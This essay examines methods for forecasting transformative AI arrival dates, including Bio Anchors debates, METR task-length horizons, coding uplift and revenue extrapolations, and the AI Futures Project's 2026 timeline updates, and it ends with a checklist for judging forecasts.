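In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali wants doubters to keep their median at Moravec's year. He later argues the same for 10^43 operations, the computation needed to rerun evolution, reasoning that an unknown error is as likely to go one way as the other.

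But in that case the direction of the likely error was predictable, because almost anything researchers learned about designing minds would reduce the computation needed to build one. A forecaster in 2006 could tell that 10^43 was probably too high without knowing which discovery was coming. Spreading the probability evenly on both sides of that estimate ignored this information.

Cotra's defenders can fairly ask what distribution to use instead, since anyone making plans has to act on one. Yudkowsky declines to give a median year, though he concedes that his behaviour implies one well before 2050. His answer is honest but not much help to someone deciding how to spend a research budget.

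Karnofsky makes the best case for a weak anchor in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He says that even a poor argument for "a few decades" improves on what most people believed, which was that transformative AI was nowhere close and could be ignored. He also says that Bio Anchors gives people who expect AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds. Readers drew different dates from the report's analysis. His own median was 40 years away, while several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less.

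*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the compute required is the hard part, and that Cotra got the estimate seriously wrong. The first claim seems right, and the brain was supposed to help with that estimate. It is too early to judge the second claim.

I side with Karnofsky on using a weak anchor when there is nothing better, and with Yudkowsky on what happens next.

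Once better evidence exists, forecasters should give the anchor little weight, and if they start to doubt that evidence, they have no special reason to move back towards the anchor.

### Treating uncertainty as delay

Humbali also argues that doubt should always push the predicted date later. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, so he put more probability into each of the next few years. His distribution had lower entropy, meaning it was less spread out. Humbali says that if Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should spread the probability out more, which moves his median towards Cotra's.

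Yudkowsky answers with a distribution whose median is 50,000 years away. It is far more spread out than his own or Cotra's, but it implies about a 99% chance that nobody builds such a machine in the next 1,000 years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. A distribution can be spread widely over the distant future and still imply extreme confidence about the next few decades.

Astral Codex Ten describes a cruder version, the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, which is to conclude that because a forecast might be wrong, everything will probably stay normal. A flawed forecast can be wrong in either direction, and Cotra's forecast now looks too late.

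Real forecasts show that being less certain needn't mean ruling out early dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave dates for an automated coder, meaning AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
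| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland is far less certain than Kokotajlo. His 90% date is 40 years later, but their 10% dates are only five months apart. Someone who needs to be ready for an early arrival should therefore prepare on almost the same schedule whichever of them is right.

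A record of past errors in one direction can be a good reason to move a date later. Lifland once moved his model's date from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and later thought 2030 looked better. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that in December 2025 he did the same with a newer model, moving its median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. His one earlier success was weak evidence that the newer model would err in the same direction, and by August 2026 his median was January 2030, earlier than the newer model's unadjusted date.

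### Forecasting from AI's own record

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the brain with METR's measure of task length, called the time horizon. If the horizon is h today, doubles every d months and has to reach H, then

months to wait = d × log2(H / h)

This is Bostrom's formula from 1998 with task length in place of computer speed. H takes the place of the brain estimate and is about as hard to determine. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his median for H, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he used, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

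Cotra also had trouble forecasting this measure. In January 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about five hours half the time. This horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be no higher than 40. Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

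Only a few weeks later, her new guess was two and a half times her old 80% mark. She had the right measure and a long record of data, but she gave too little weight to signs that the trend had recently sped up.

The measure was also becoming less precise. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its collection had only 19 programming tasks longer than eight hours and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra doubts that the idea of a time horizon works at all for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one small bug, but a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. If AI agents can divide the work well enough, a horizon of a few weeks might suffice for projects of any length, and H could be much smaller than it seems.

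The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. On software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check, it is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, which would take about 17 months at Kokotajlo's rate.

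### Coding speed-up and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other measures. Its favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the amount above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

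5 × log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

which gives May 2028.

The starting value, which is how much AI helps programmers today, is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, which probably lowered the result. Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4 in a survey, but people may overestimate how much their tools help them. With the other two inputs unchanged, a starting value of 1.04 gives the spring of 2030 and a value of 4 gives September 2027. Somebody could narrow this gap of about two and a half years by measuring today's uplift much better.

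Revenue is easier to measure but less closely tied to ability. In December 2025 the leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and that figure was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace they would earn $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The forecasters admit that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off. The August version of their forecast ties revenue to Epoch AI's index of model ability, but they still have to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder.

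Kokotajlo's estimates based on task length, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the uncertain inputs to all three himself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs for it.

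The group also compares events with its own scenario, *AI 2027*. Few forecasters publish enough detail to allow such a comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. The percentage depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while taking the predictions one by one gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

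### How the dates moved in 2026

| Update | What changed | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model based on task length | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Faster doubling, lower requirement | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Uplift and revenue added | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These dates are for the automated coder. The August dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group hadn't made that clear before, so a small part of the shift in dates could come from a change in the question.

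In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) considered a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company has reached it when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now thought this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

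The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the estimate as 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI would have sped up progress about 1.7-fold, the figure the AI Futures Project used. The same calculation gives 1.1 for METR's lowest alternative estimate and 2.5 for its highest.

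The AI Futures Project's model used distributions for its inputs, as Hobbhahn had recommended for Cotra's. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. Distributions make surprises less likely, but they don't account for mistakes in how the model works.

To get new dates, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. Half of those reached the superhuman researcher by February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. This filtering is the least secure step in the update. Fewer than one run in 25 matched what happened, so the model may be wrong in a way that the runs they kept share. The forecasters looked for the reason so few runs matched but reached no firm conclusion.

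*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people revising their dates after the same report, so their new forecasts don't independently confirm one another. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, many of these dates will have to move later for the same reason.

### A checklist for judging a forecast

1. Find out exactly what event the forecast is about, and whether it assumes that governments and companies won't slow things down. Check that an update still refers to the same event.
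2. Find the threshold. It may be a number of FLOP, a task length, an uplift or a level of revenue, and it is usually a guess.
3. Change the least researched input by more than the forecaster did, and see how far the date moves.
4. If the forecast multiplies steps, ask whether each one is really necessary, and imagine that all the earlier ones have already succeeded before judging the next.
5. Ask for a reason why the median is where it is. A wide range around it isn't one.
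6. Look at the date by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance, as well as the median.
7. When several methods agree, check whether the same person chose the inputs or the same report supplied the evidence.
8. Look for predictions about the next year or two, and for an honest account of how the previous ones turned out.
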